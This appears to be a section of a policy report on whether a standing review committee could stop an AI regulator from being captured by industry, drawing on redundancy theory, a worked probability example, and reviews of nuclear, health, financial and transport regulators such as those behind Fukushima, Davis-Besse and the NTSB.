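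Hiriart and colleagues' result is useful for designing real institutions because it allows for the possibility that either body could be corrupted. But it depends on the investigator gaining from honest reporting and on its findings having consequences for the company. The Sentinel could offer its staff prestige for accurate reports, as Levine hoped, but it could not fine anyone. The theory therefore gives stronger support to a committee whose findings lead to action than to one that only publishes them.

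There is a little empirical evidence. *Does the Separation of Regulatory Powers Reduce the Threat of Capture?* examines how investors reacted when the US government divided one maritime agency's duties between two new agencies. Investors treated the split as bad news for shipping companies, as Laffont and Martimort's theory would predict. However, share prices reflect only what investors expected, and dividing an agency's duties is different from adding a body to review it.

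### When both bodies fail together

A committee that reviews the regulator adds much less protection if the same thing weakens both bodies, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Both might hire from the same few AI companies, rely on the same developer's tests and believe the same reassuring theory about the risks. This can happen without anyone bribing either body. Separating them makes secret deals more difficult but doesn't correct a belief they already share.

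The committee can reduce the overlap by recruiting from different fields. If the regulator mostly employs machine-learning engineers, the committee might rely more on accident investigators, statisticians, and safety engineers from aviation or nuclear power. It would still need some AI experts to avoid being misled, and those experts could have links to the developers. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, political scientist Scott Sagan's 2004 article on guards at American nuclear sites, describes another danger, which is that an extra safeguard can itself cause a failure. Another jet engine helps if one engine stops, but it also adds to the chance that an engine will catch fire and destroy the aircraft. Similarly, each new guard might be working for terrorists. A committee with access to every secret test result would give thieves another place to steal them from, so its security would have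 to match the regulator's.

Sagan also warned of shirking, where people make less effort because they expect someone else to catch the problem. An official at the AI regulator might approve a doubtful application, assuming the committee would object if the doubts were serious, while the committee might believe the official had already checked.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that Sagan's argument is a warning and does not prove that more guards do harm. In one of Sagan's illustrations, a lone guard is 75 per cent effective, and each extra guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness, so six guards are useless. But two guards, each 60 per cent effective and failing independently, would still stop 84 per cent of attacks. Each would have to fall below 50 per cent before the pair did worse than one guard. Bunn also found that modest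 changes to the assumed rate of shirking completely changed the results for larger forces, and there was no public data on the true rate.

Adding people can also make each person more effective. Some guards at American nuclear plants had said they would probably run from an attack because they expected to be hopelessly outgunned, and Bunn thought reinforcements might persuade them to stay. Similarly, an official might be more willing to resist pressure from a developer if she knew a committee would later read her reasons and might support her.

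Officials are less likely to shirk if the regulator and the committee do different work. If the committee reviewed the regulator's decisions after release and never approved models itself, no official could rely on it to stop a dangerous model. It could examine files of its choice without notice, as inspectors did when they rechecked the work of Gujarat's pollution auditors.

False reassurance is harder to prevent. Sagan's remaining concern was overcompensation, in which people who feel safer take greater risks. Ghaffarzadegan (2008) tested Sagan's ideas with a computer simulation in *How a System Backfires*. Adding guards could make security worse because some might be infiltrators, and shirking aggravated the problem. Overcompensation alone did not cause a failure, but it made the system more vulnerable to infiltration. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions, including a fixed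 capacity to supervise the guards.

A review committee could reassure legislators so much that they stop asking questions about the AI regulator, or give up other protections such as state laws and the right to sue. The committee should therefore report how much it examined as well as what it found. A finding of no sign of capture is much less reassuring if the committee read only six of 400 files.

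### Ignored advice, blame and the reviewer's reviewer

The regulator may ignore the advice of a committee that can only report. Levine expected the Sentinel's prominence to make this difficult, but Davies noted that legislators usually hope to avoid dealing with financial regulation for a decade at a time. A law could require the regulator to accept each recommendation or explain publicly, by a deadline, why it will not. The regulator could easily write an empty explanation, though critics and journalists could use a series of them against it. Giving the committee power to overrule the regulator would solve the problem more directly, but it would make the committee a second regulator, with its own decisions to defend, and give developers much more reason to capture it.

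Fear of blame could also make officials defensive. They might write down fewer doubts, avoid asking for tests that could produce awkward results, or refuse every difficult application because nobody investigates a refusal. The committee could examine unjustified refusals and delays as well as approvals. It could also treat concealment more harshly than honest mistakes, so that officials would be safer recording their doubts than hiding them. Some fear of blame would be healthy, though. In Davies's account of Britain before the crisis, nearly all the criticism of regulators was for being too strict, and a committee that also criticised leniency would have made the pressure more even.

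Levine admits that the Sentinel would not be immune to "mistakes and corruption itself". Hiriart and colleagues' model does not require an endless series of reviewers, however, because separating the regulator from its reviewer helps even if a company can corrupt both. The committee would also be a less valuable target than the regulator, since it could not grant a licence. The regulator could answer the committee's criticisms in public, so each body would have some ability to expose the other.

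Publication is the best protection against a captured committee. Where test results must stay secret, committee members could publish short dissents, as the cleared experts could under tripartism. This would work only if at least one member was willing to object.

### A worked example

Suppose, with invented probabilities, that an AI regulator has a 30 per cent chance of being captured. If it is, the committee notices 60 per cent of the time, and the government acts on that finding half the time. The committee therefore corrects 30 per cent of cases (0.6 × 0.5), and the chance of uncorrected capture falls from 30 to 21 per cent:

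0.30 × (1 − 0.60 × 0.50) = 0.21

If the influence that captured the regulator also halves the committee's chance of noticing the capture, uncorrected capture falls only to 25.5 per cent. The committee then provides half the benefit it otherwise would, even though it still exists and its budget has not been cut.

| Situation | Regulator captured | Committee notices | Government acts | Capture left uncorrected |
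|---|---|---|---|---|
| No committee | 30% | – | – | 30% |
| Committee as assumed | 30% | 60% | 50% | 21% |
| Industry influence weakens committee | 30% | 30% | 50% | 25.5% |
| Committee always notices | 30% | 100% | 50% | 15% |
| Government always acts | 30% | 60% | 100% | 12% |
| Capture less likely to begin with | 20% | 60% | 50% | 14% |

The chance that the regulator is captured in the first place matters most. Cutting it by 10 percentage points lowers the chance of uncorrected capture by 7 points, while raising the chance of action by 10 points lowers it by 1.8, and raising the chance of noticing by 10 points lowers it by 1.5. Rules on money, staff and auditors make capture less likely to begin with, so they would be worth more than an equal improvement in the committee, unless they were much harder to achieve. A committee could also make capture less likely if developers and officials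 expected it to catch them.

It helps more to raise whichever chance is lower, that the committee notices a problem or that the government acts on its report. In the original example, the government's chance of acting is lower. Once industry influence has cut the chance of noticing to 30 per cent, however, protecting the committee's independence does more good than getting a better response to its reports.

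A committee might falsely reassure legislators, who could then relax other safeguards. By the same arithmetic, the public would be worse off than with no committee if this raised the original chance of capture from 30 per cent to more than about 43 per cent. With the weakened committee, the threshold would be just over 35 per cent.

In these figures, capture is either present or absent, although Moss and Carpenter stress that it comes in degrees and in more than one form. The figures also leave out false alarms. Suppose the committee wrongly reported capture at a tenth of the sound regulators. Out of 100 regulators, it would correctly identify 18 captured ones and wrongly accuse 7 others, so more than a quarter of its accusations would be false. That would give governments a defensible reason to ignore it, and the chance of action might fall below 50 per cent.

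## How have standing reviewers of regulators performed?

Nobody has measured how often a reviewing committee notices a captured regulator, or how often a government acts on the committee's findings. The best available evidence is the record of bodies that already review regulators in nuclear power, health care and finance. Governments created most of them to make regulators more effective, without thinking much about capture. Still, a reviewer that overlooks ordinary failures is unlikely to notice capture, which people have more reason to hide.

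| Reviewer | Who appoints and pays it | What it can see | Must the regulator respond? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Safety Commission, Japan (1978–2012) | The prime minister appointed five commissioners; the state paid | Licence applications, and reports it demanded from the regulator | The minister had to consider its opinion |
| Review mission to Japan (2007) | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sent the team at Japan's request | What Japan supplied, plus interviews and site visits | No |
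| Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, US | The regulator appoints and pays the members | Licence applications and staff analyses | Not by law, but staff normally reply in writing |
| Inspector General of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, US | The president appoints, with Senate approval; Congress sets the budget | Almost all the regulator's records, and its staff | It must decide on audit recommendations but can reject them |
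| Professional Standards Authority, UK | The Privy Council and devolved governments appoint most of the board; the regulators pay fees | Performance data, sampled case files and final misconduct decisions | No, but the Authority can appeal individual decisions in court |
| Financial Regulator Assessment Authority, Australia | The government appoints three members; the Treasury supplies staff | Information it requests from the regulators | No, but its reports go to Parliament |

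### Japan's double check

Japan created its Nuclear Safety Commission in 1978, after a radiation incident on the nuclear-powered ship *Mutsu* shook public confidence. For two decades the commission relied on staff from the Science and Technology Agency, which also served the body that set policy on developing nuclear energy. In 1999 an accident at a fuel factory in Tokaimura killed two workers. The government then moved the commission to the Prime Minister's Office and raised its staff from 20 to 92, according to the IAEA's *Historical Development of the Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Nuclear Safety*.

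On paper, Japan's commission was a strong reviewer. When a company applied to build a reactor or make a major change to one, NISA examined the design and the commission then examined it again. The minister had to consider the commission's opinion before granting a licence. Yet foreign experts who reviewed the system in 2007 noted that no conflicting positions had emerged so far. This may mean that NISA's reviews were excellent, or that the two bodies settled their differences in private. Both bodies also worked from the same assumptions.

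The commission wrote the guides that NISA used to judge applications, so if a guide was wrong, NISA would apply it and the commission would confirm that NISA had followed it. In 1992 the commission declared the risk of a severe accident so low that such accidents "could not occur from an engineering viewpoint", and it left further precautions to the companies. IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* points out that the calculations behind this claim covered equipment failures and human errors but left out earthquakes and tsunamis. In the same period, the commission asked the utilities to draft its reasoning on blackouts.

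The commission had few occasions to review Fukushima Daiichi, because the double check applied only to new reactors and major changes. The plant had received its licence in 1966, before the commission existed, on the assumption that no tsunami there would exceed 3.1 metres. Owners reviewed their plants' safety every ten years, and until 2003 the government examined those reviews and reported on them to the commission. That year the reviews became compulsory, but owners no longer had to submit the results. The reviews did not cover a plant's design or reassess dangers such as tsunamis.

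A better opportunity came in 2006, when the commission revised its earthquake guide and NISA asked companies to recheck their plants. But the guide contained no concrete criteria for tsunamis, and the recheck was voluntary. TEPCO had not finished its recheck when the tsunami struck in March 2011.

Even an excellent reviewer might not have predicted the size of the wave. Government investigators interviewed several seismologists for *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents* and found that they had generally not expected a magnitude-9 earthquake in that area. But a reviewer did not need a forecast to ask what would happen if water reached the generators. The commission had discouraged that question by treating severe accidents as practically impossible.

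Haruki Madarame, who chaired the commission at the time of the disaster, told the parliamentary inquiry in 2012 that Japan had spent its time finding excuses not to adopt improved foreign standards. He also acknowledged receiving about 4 million yen in donations from Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, a reactor manufacturer, but denied that the money had influenced him. The donations can't explain decisions the commission made in 1992. The inquiry reported that the commission, NISA, TEPCO and the industry ministry had all failed to develop "the most basic safety requirements", as quoted by Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway tracks.

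Japan's double check is a clear example of common-cause failure. The second body had legal powers, about 100 staff and direct access to the prime minister, but it shared the first body's belief on the point it most needed to question.

### Six days in Tokyo

In June 2007, ten senior regulators from nine countries spent six days in Japan reviewing its nuclear regulator, NISA. They worked for the IAEA, which sets international nuclear safety standards. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007) describes such a mission as a way for regulators to learn from one another, "neither an inspection nor an audit". Japan requested the visit, chose its scope and supplied a self-assessment in advance. The team also interviewed officials, visited a power station and watched an inspection.

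The team noticed several weaknesses that later mattered. Precautions against severe accidents were voluntary, and owners did not have to send NISA the results of their ten-year safety reviews. The team found the division of roles between NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission unclear. It warned that moving officials to new jobs every two or three years could weaken regulation. It observed that incidents at foreign plants had usually not led to precautions in Japan until something similar happened in Japan.

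But the team described these problems mildly. It addressed severe accidents in its eighth suggestion, a weaker category than a recommendation, which said that NISA should "continue to develop" its approach. This was not among the team's five high-priority matters. The team praised Japan for continuously updating its laws and called NISA "effectively independent" of the agency that promoted nuclear energy, suggesting only that the law might reflect this independence more clearly.

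After the Fukushima disaster, The Japan Times' *Time to give nuke watchdog teeth* (2011) claimed that an IAEA mission had advised Japan in 2007 to safeguard its regulator's independence. The mission's own text is much weaker. In 2015 the IAEA concluded that the regulator, NISA, had lacked the legal independence it needed because it answered to the minister responsible for promoting nuclear power, and that nobody had taken effective action on the 2007 mission's suggestion about severe accidents.

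The team may have been polite because it depended on Japan's cooperation. A government does not have to invite reviewers, and member states do not have to adopt the IAEA's safety standards. The reviewers were also regulators, who might one day host a mission themselves. But the short visit could explain much of the result even if the reviewers were willing to criticise. Six days is little time to test a government's account of its own system, particularly when that government supplies most of the documents.

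Stronger advice might have made a difference. More than three years passed between the final report and the tsunami, probably long enough to install watertight doors and place spare generators on higher ground. But the IAEA could not order either measure, and NISA had little legal power to impose new standards on old plants.

Japan responded better to the next mission, in January 2016. IAEA (2016) reported that the new Nuclear Regulation Authority had shown independence and transparency but needed greater technical competence. The AP's report of the visit, *IAEA* (2016), quoted the Authority's chairman accepting that he needed to improve inspections and staffing. Masakazu Shima, a Japanese regulator who assisted the team, said that the 2007 mission had also raised the inspection problem and that Japan had never acted on it. His criticism was a little harsh, because Japan had made its inspections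 somewhat more flexible in 2009.

Japan's parliament changed the inspection law in 2017. When an IAEA team returned in 2020, its leader said Japan had made "considerable headway", according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA notes strengthened safety inspections in Japan*. The IAEA had no more power over Japan in 2016 than in 2007, but the regulator and the public mood had changed after the disaster. The return visit may also have helped, because officials knew that someone would check whether they had kept their promises.

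### Dissent inside the American regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, appoints the members of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. The committee has at most 15 members, mostly engineers and scientists, who serve four-year terms. They review licence applications and safety rules before the NRC makes its decision. Japan's commission did similar work and was formally more independent.

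The committee nevertheless has a history of open disagreement. In 1956 it advised the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, that there was not enough information to show that Fermi 1, a reactor planned near Detroit, could operate safely at its site. The Atomic Energy Commission, which also promoted nuclear power, approved construction anyway and tried to keep the advice from the public. Members of Congress were furious, and in 1957 Congress gave the committee a basis in law and required it to publish its report on each licence application.

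Some of Fermi 1's fuel melted in 1966 after a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant. Nobody was hurt. The committee had not predicted that particular fault, so the accident doesn't quite prove it right. But Congress's response gave later members a way to disagree without the regulator being able to conceal it.

The committee has also changed reactor designs and rules. In the mid-1960s its members were among the first to warn that a melting core might break through a reactor's containment. The Atomic Energy Commission set up a task force on the problem and later tightened its requirements for emergency cooling. In 2020 members questioned whether water low in boron, which absorbs neutrons, could collect inside a small reactor designed by NuScale and restart the nuclear reaction after a shutdown. NuScale altered the design before the NRC approved it.

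These were engineering problems, and the members had the expertise to recognise them. The committee is less suited to judging the NRC itself, and does not normally examine whether the agency's managers give way to companies or fail to enforce the rules. The NRC can also decide how much work to give the committee beyond what the law requires, and in May 2025 the president ordered it to keep that extra work to a minimum.

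### The delayed inspection at Davis-Besse

The NRC's Inspector General has broader access to the agency and is more independent of it. The office audits the NRC and investigates misconduct, much as the Interior Department's inspector general did at the MMS. The NRC Inspector General's 2002 report on the Davis-Besse power station in Ohio is a rare example of a standing reviewer working out why a regulator was lenient.

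In 2001 engineers found dangerous cracks in metal tubes that pass through the lid of a reactor vessel in South Carolina. The NRC asked the owners of similar reactors to check their tubes, and expected the reactors most at risk to be checked by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which ran the Davis-Besse plant, wanted to wait until it shut the plant for refuelling the following spring. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant by 31 December. After negotiations, they dropped the order and let the plant run until 16 February 2002.

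In March, workers discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick still held back the high-pressure water inside. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost coolant and the plant would have had to rely on its emergency systems.

After interviewing the officials involved and reading their internal papers, the Inspector General's staff concluded that the NRC had allowed the delay largely to reduce FirstEnergy's costs. They also found that officials had informally come to require near-absolute proof of danger before shutting a plant, although the NRC's actual standard was reasonable assurance that the plant was safe. An AI agency could likewise begin to require proof that a model is dangerous, even though the law requires the developer to prove it safe.

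Richard Meserve, the NRC's chairman, rejected the conclusion about money and defended his staff, with some justification. Officials had been worried about cracked tubes, and nobody at the NRC knew about the hole. FirstEnergy later admitted that employees had given the agency false information about the lid's condition. Under Carpenter and Moss's standard, one generous decision would not establish capture, though the informal burden of proof might have affected many plants.

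The NRC changed a good deal after Davis-Besse, but it is hard to credit the Inspector General with much of it. An internal NRC task force had already made 51 recommendations by September 2002, three months before the Inspector General reported. In February 2003 the NRC ordered regular inspections of reactor lids. In 2004 the GAO returned to the more awkward question of when to shut down a plant and recommended specific guidance. The NRC disagreed that it needed any, and was less willing to change how it weighed a company's costs than how it looked for corrosion.

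The inquiry also came after the danger had passed. It could explain the delay to future officials, but no reviewer had examined the decision while the plant was still running.

### Grades for the nurses' regulator

Britain's Professional Standards Authority oversees ten regulators of health and social care professions. Each year it reports how many of its standards each regulator has met. The largest regulator is the Nursing and Midwifery Council (NMC), which registers more than 800,000 people and can stop them from practising.

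During the mid-2010s the Authority found that the NMC met most of the 24 standards it then used. In May 2018 the Authority published a far more critical study of how the NMC had handled complaints about midwives at Furness General Hospital in north-west England. An earlier inquiry had found that different care might have saved 11 babies and one mother there between 2004 and 2013. The NMC took up to eight years to conclude the cases and failed to act on information from the police for almost two years. It also dealt badly with bereaved families, including a father whose evidence it wrongly dismissed. The NMC's chief executive announced her resignation just before the study appeared.

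The study was independent of the NMC, but the same Authority had produced the much more favourable yearly grades, using different evidence. For the grades, it relied mainly on statistics, policies and samples of cases. For the 2018 study, which the health secretary had requested, it followed a single group of cases from the first complaint to the last hearing and listened to the families. Delays reported as a yearly average are much less alarming than delays during which the midwives named in the complaints are still delivering babies.

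The NMC set up a support service for patients and families and promised to treat them better. By 2022–23 it met 17 of the 18 standards then in place, failing only the one on how long cases took. Then a whistleblower told journalists about racism and a culture of fear inside the organisation, and the NMC commissioned an outside review from Nazir Afzal, a former chief prosecutor, and the consultancy Rise Associates.

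A July 2024 report on the Nursing and Midwifery Council (NMC) described bullying, racism and staff in distress. It also linked the NMC's culture to poor decisions and long delays, which left some dangerous nurses in practice and made other nurses wait years to clear their names. Six people who were or had been under investigation had died by suicide or suspected suicide since April 2023.

The Professional Standards Authority's standards covered equality, but mainly as it affected registrants and the public, and none dealt directly with the internal culture of the Nursing and Midwifery Council (NMC). A regulator could therefore meet 17 of 18 standards and still be failing badly. The Authority has since consulted on adding leadership and culture to its standards, and its next review found that the NMC met far fewer standards.

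The Professional Standards Authority criticised the Nursing and Midwifery Council year after year for handling cases slowly, but a backlog of thousands remained. Publishing a grade was not enough to fix a fault that everyone acknowledged. The Authority has had more success with its stronger power to appeal to a court when a regulator's panel treats a dangerous practitioner too leniently. It appeals in only a small share of cases, and usually wins or reaches an agreement with the regulator. Those appeals can correct a bad decision about one nurse, but they do not affect cases that never reach a hearing.

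Shipton (2025), in *The Regulatory State*, describes both problems as common. He argues that measures of regulators' effectiveness are immature and often track what a regulator does instead of whether it achieves its purpose. He says inquiries set up after each scandal treat symptoms without changing the design of the whole system. Shipton chaired Australia's corporate regulator until 2021, so he has reason to argue that regulators seldom deserve all the blame. But the NMC's record supports his point about measurement. An AI agency could likewise score well for processing applications on time while its officials accepted whatever the developers told them.

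### Australia's reviewer without members

Australia set up a body specifically to review how effective its financial regulators are. In 2019 a royal commission, a powerful public inquiry led by the former judge Kenneth Hayne, reported on widespread misconduct by banks and insurers. Hayne criticised the country's two main financial regulators for being too reluctant to take companies to court. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) polices companies and markets, and the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) supervises the financial soundness of banks, insurers and pension funds. Hayne recommended a permanent authority, independent of government, to assess both regulators at least every two years.

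Parliament created the Financial Regulator Assessment Authority (FRAA) in June 2021. It had three members and would report to Parliament every two years, according to the trade publication Investor Daily. Dastoor (2021) reported in *Govt appoints inaugural FRAA board* that the first chair was Nicholas Moore, a former chief executive of the investment bank Macquarie. The other members were Craig Drummond, a former senior executive at National Australia Bank, and Gina Cass-Gottlieb, a partner at a commercial law firm.

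All three understood the industry well, and there is no evidence that they protected it. But two former bankers were an odd choice to judge regulators that a royal commission had just found too soft on banks. If they saw cooperation between banks and regulators as normal, they might not have recognised excessive leniency.

In 2022 the FRAA found ASIC generally effective and capable in the areas it examined, which included licensing and the monitoring of companies. It recommended that ASIC make better use of data and technology, set clearer performance measures and improve relations with those it regulates. ASIC accepted the recommendations. The FRAA's 2023 review of APRA, which concentrated on pension funds, was similarly favourable.

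In July 2024 a Senate committee reached the opposite conclusion about ASIC, after an inquiry into its investigations and enforcement. It said ASIC had comprehensively failed and recommended splitting it in two. The committee's chair was an opposition senator and a prominent critic of ASIC. The two verdicts are only partly in conflict, because the FRAA's review had not concentrated on enforcement. Hayne had complained most about enforcement, but the FRAA, which was created in response to his report, left it for later.

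By then the government had cut the reviews back. In its May 2023 budget, two years after the FRAA began, it announced that they would be held every five years instead of every two, as the trade publication ifa reported. The government argued that a longer cycle would allow more comprehensive reviews and give the regulators time to carry out the recommendations. Both aims are reasonable, but under a five-year cycle a regulator could begin to favour the industry just after one review and go unexamined until most of the officials responsible had left.

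Parliament has since put the longer cycle into law, and the FRAA no longer needs to have any members between reviews. In August 2026 it had a secretariat in the Treasury and was waiting for a new panel. Its next reports are due by 30 June 2028, almost six years after the last review of ASIC. Without members, nobody at the FRAA has the authority to start an inquiry or speak publicly if a scandal breaks, even though the government has neither abolished the FRAA nor attacked its findings.

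### Which features went with visible change?

Formal independence did not reliably predict how well these reviewers performed. The NRC appoints and funds its advisory committee, yet the committee's work has led to changes in reactor designs. The FRAA had its own statute and a mandate to judge effectiveness, but it had few visible effects on either regulator before it stopped work. Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission had the right to demand information, but this did not help much because the commission was rarely inclined to use what it learned to challenge the prevailing view.

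Published disagreement looks more useful. Since 1957 the NRC and its predecessor have had to answer their advisory committee's doubts in public. The committee raises them before the licence is granted, when changing a design is still fairly cheap. Japan's commission also gave its opinion before licensing and had begun to open its committees' discussions to the public, but the openness achieved little because the members did not dissent.

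The reviewers differed most clearly in whether they studied a regulator's system or followed particular decisions. The IAEA mission, the NMC's yearly grades and the FRAA's two reports were broad and mostly reassuring. The Davis-Besse and Furness inquiries traced a few decisions through the files and found serious failings. A committee reviewing an AI regulator might learn less from reading its procedures than from tracing three approvals from the first test result to the final signature.

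However, detailed inquiries usually begin after someone knows that something has gone wrong, so it isn't surprising that they find fault. To learn how much the depth of an inquiry helps in finding fault, a reviewer would have to examine randomly chosen ordinary decisions in the same depth. None of these bodies appears to have done this for the regulator as a whole.

Reviewers' findings also did not always lead to change. The Professional Standards Authority complained for years about delays that the NMC did not eliminate, though the Authority's court appeals did change the outcomes of individual cases. The IAEA's advice on inspections had more effect once Japan had a new regulator and the reviewers came back to check. In several cases the largest reforms followed a disaster or public row, including the Tokaimura accident, Fukushima and the row over concealed advice on Fermi 1. The reviewers'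 reports may have influenced what governments then did, but much of the pressure to act came from these events.

Six reviewers are far too few to show which of these features causes change. Even five yes-or-no features, such as published dissent or return visits, can combine in 32 ways. Two of the six are tied to the same disaster, and several are well known because the regulator they watched had failed. Nobody can observe how many bad decisions officials avoided because they expected a reviewer to read the file.

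The Professional Standards Authority could provide better evidence because it has graded about ten regulators for more than a decade, using broadly similar standards. Researchers could check whether the regulators with the worst grades later had the most serious failures, or whether good grades often came shortly before a scandal, as with the Nursing and Midwifery Council (NMC).

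## Do independent investigations of failures change regulators?

Investigators who arrive after an accident have an advantage over a yearly reviewer, because nobody can tell them that the system is working. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has investigated air crashes and serious accidents in other kinds of transport since 1967. It names a probable cause and recommends changes. It can demand evidence, but it cannot order an airline, a manufacturer or the FAA to do anything. The NTSB says Congress also expects it to evaluate how well government agencies keep transport safe, so its role closely resembles that of a committee reviewing an AI regulator.

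### The DC-10 cargo door

Congress first placed the NTSB inside the new Department of Transportation, which also contains the FAA. The NTSB was still there on 12 June 1972, when the rear cargo door blew off an American Airlines DC-10 over Windsor, Ontario. The sudden loss of pressure in the hold made part of the cabin floor collapse onto the control cables beneath it. The pilots landed in Detroit, and all 67 people on board survived. The NTSB found that the door's latches had not closed fully, even though a baggage handler had forced the outside handle shut and the door looked locked.

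On 6 July the board recommended that the FAA require a lock whose handle could not close unless the locking pins were in place. It also recommended requiring vents between the cabin and the hold, so that losing a door would not make the floor collapse.

By then the FAA had settled the matter with the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas. An FAA regional office had drafted a directive to make repairs compulsory. John Shaffer, the head of the FAA, instead agreed by telephone with Jackson McGowen, who ran the company's Douglas division, that the company would ask airlines to make the repairs. This "gentleman's agreement" avoided the publicity of a compulsory order while the DC-10 was competing for sales with a similar Lockheed airliner. Shaffer told the NTSB within days that the FAA was considering further changes to the door and that full venting might not be feasible.

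One DC-10 still at the factory that summer later went to Turkish Airlines. Its records listed an important repair to the door that workers had not made. On 3 March 1974 the door blew out shortly after the plane left Paris. The floor collapsed, the pilots lost control, and all 346 people on board died, as many as in the two 737 MAX crashes combined. The FAA then made changes to the door compulsory, and in 1975 it required better venting and stronger floors on large airliners.

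The vents or redesigned lock that the NTSB wanted would probably have saved the Turkish plane. A compulsory directive might not have, since the false records could have misled an FAA inspector too. Dan Applegate, an engineer at Convair, which built the DC-10's fuselage, also warned in June 1972 that cargo doors would inevitably come open and that this would usually destroy the plane. Convair's managers did not pass his warning to McDonnell Douglas, partly because Convair might have had to pay for the redesign.

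### A separate board and a deadline

The Independent Safety Board Act of 1974 took the National Transportation Safety Board out of the Department of Transportation. Congress wanted the board to be free to reach conclusions "that may be critical" of the regulators, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Transportation safety board urges changes but can’t require them*. The president appoints the board's five members with the Senate's approval.

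Under the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Transportation must also answer each recommendation in writing within 90 days. The Secretary can accept the recommendation, accept part of it or refuse it, but must give a timetable for whatever the department accepts and reasons for whatever it refuses. The board publishes the answers and sends Congress comments on the department's progress reports, as FindLaw's *Secretary of Transportation's responses to safety recommendations* shows.

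A deadline for replying would have achieved little on its own in 1972, because Shaffer replied promptly. The requirement to give reasons might have helped more, because he could not have openly refused the vents without explaining why the FAA thought it safe to leave the floor as it was.

### What the adoption rate leaves out

The NTSB has issued more than 15,800 recommendations since 1967, according to its *Safety Recommendations*. In 2025 it issued 131 and, counting both new and earlier recommendations, closed 67 as acceptable and nine as unacceptable. The NTSB can't order anyone to follow its recommendations, but in 2019 it said that recipients had on average acted favourably on more than 80 per cent of them.

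But the adoption rate gives a change to a training manual the same weight as a new device on every airliner. Suppose the board makes 90 recommendations that are cheap for industry and 10 that are expensive. If recipients adopt 85 of the cheap ones and none of the expensive ones, the adoption rate is 85 per cent, although a captured regulator would be most likely to resist the expensive ones.

The rate overstates the board's influence in other ways. Recommendations go to manufacturers, airlines and state governments as well as to regulators, so the rate does not measure the FAA's behaviour. About 1,200 recommendations are open at any time, some of them for many years. The NTSB also counts an alternative action as acceptable if it is satisfied with the result. A recommendation can count as a success even if the regulator adopts it only after a second disaster or would have carried it out anyway.

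The National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) recommendations appear to fare worse where the board has pressed hardest. A review of 19 aviation recommendations linked to its "Most Wanted" list found that seven had received unacceptable responses (Werfelman, *NTSB*). The board has given the same rating to 11 of the FAA's 33 responses to safety recommendations after a regional jet and an Army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people (Shepardson, 2026, *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*). These ratings are early and the FAA may still change its answers, so they are not directly comparable with the figures for closed recommendations.

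The main dispute is over ADS-B In, equipment that shows pilots where nearby aircraft are. The NTSB has recommended it since 2008, according to WTOP News' *NTSB chair slams House aviation bill as ‘watered-down’ after 67 deaths* (2026). Its chair, Jennifer Homendy, said the equipment could have warned the jet's pilots 59 seconds before the collision and the helicopter's crew 48 seconds before. The FAA's administrator said in July 2026 that the agency could act without Congress but would prefer direction from it. In September the NTSB said the FAA still had not indicated whether it would write a rule.

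The FAA did make other changes soon after the crash to keep helicopters and planes apart near the airport, and it made some of them permanent a week before the board's hearing in January 2026. But AP's *Investigators say deadly midair collision near DC followed years of ignored warnings* (2026) describes a very similar near miss in 2013, after which the FAA failed to move the helicopter route. The agency also turned down a regional supervisor's 2023 request to reduce traffic at the airport.

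A dispute over fires in cargo holds followed the same course. After a fire on an airliner in 1988, the NTSB asked the FAA to require smoke detectors and extinguishers in a common type of hold. In 1993 the FAA decided that the benefits did not justify the cost. In 1996 a fire in such a hold brought down a ValuJet plane in Florida, killing 110 people. The FAA required the equipment in 1998.

Regulators can fairly defend some of these refusals. The FAA has to weigh the cost of a rule against the lives it would save, while the NTSB can recommend anything that would make travel safer. A regulator that accepted every recommendation would sometimes waste money that could save more lives elsewhere. The Lawrence Journal-World also points out that some recommendations require more than existing technology can do. A refusal is therefore weak evidence of capture, though publishing it lets others judge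 the reasons.

### Naming the regulator as a cause

The board's report on Windsor had blamed the door and the way it was closed. Its report on the Boeing door plug went further. In January 2024 the plug, a panel covering an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9. Everyone on board survived. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel so that others could repair some rivets, and nobody replaced the four bolts that held it in place.

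In its 2025 report, the NTSB blamed Boeing for failing to train, guide and supervise its workers adequately. It said the FAA had contributed, because the agency's audits and enforcement had failed to identify repeated faults in how Boeing handled the removal of parts, or to make Boeing correct them. The board asked the FAA to plan its audits better and to improve its records so that inspectors could recognise recurring faults. An AI reviewing committee would need to make this sort of finding, which explains how the regulator missed the problem without requiring proof that anyone meant to help the company.

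The FAA had already tightened its supervision of Boeing by then. Within three weeks of the accident it limited Boeing's production of the 737 MAX, and it sent more inspectors to the factories. In June 2024 Mike Whitaker, then its administrator, told senators that the agency had been "too hands off". The accident probably caused most of these changes. If the report has any influence, it will be on whether the FAA keeps up the closer supervision once public attention fades.

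The NTSB did show during the investigation that publicity can get a company to cooperate. In March 2024 Homendy told senators that Boeing still had not given investigators the names of the workers who handled these doors, and Boeing supplied a full list the same day.

### The Chemical Safety Board

Congress created a similar investigator for chemical accidents, the US Chemical Safety Board, in 1990, but it did not start work until 1998. The board has five seats, a budget of about $14 million a year and no power to issue rules. The Environmental Protection Agency and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety, have 180 days to answer its recommendations.

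The US Chemical Safety Board investigated the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people. The board criticised the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) as well as BP, finding that OSHA had carried out very few of the detailed inspections that might have revealed the danger. In 2007 OSHA began a national programme of refinery inspections.

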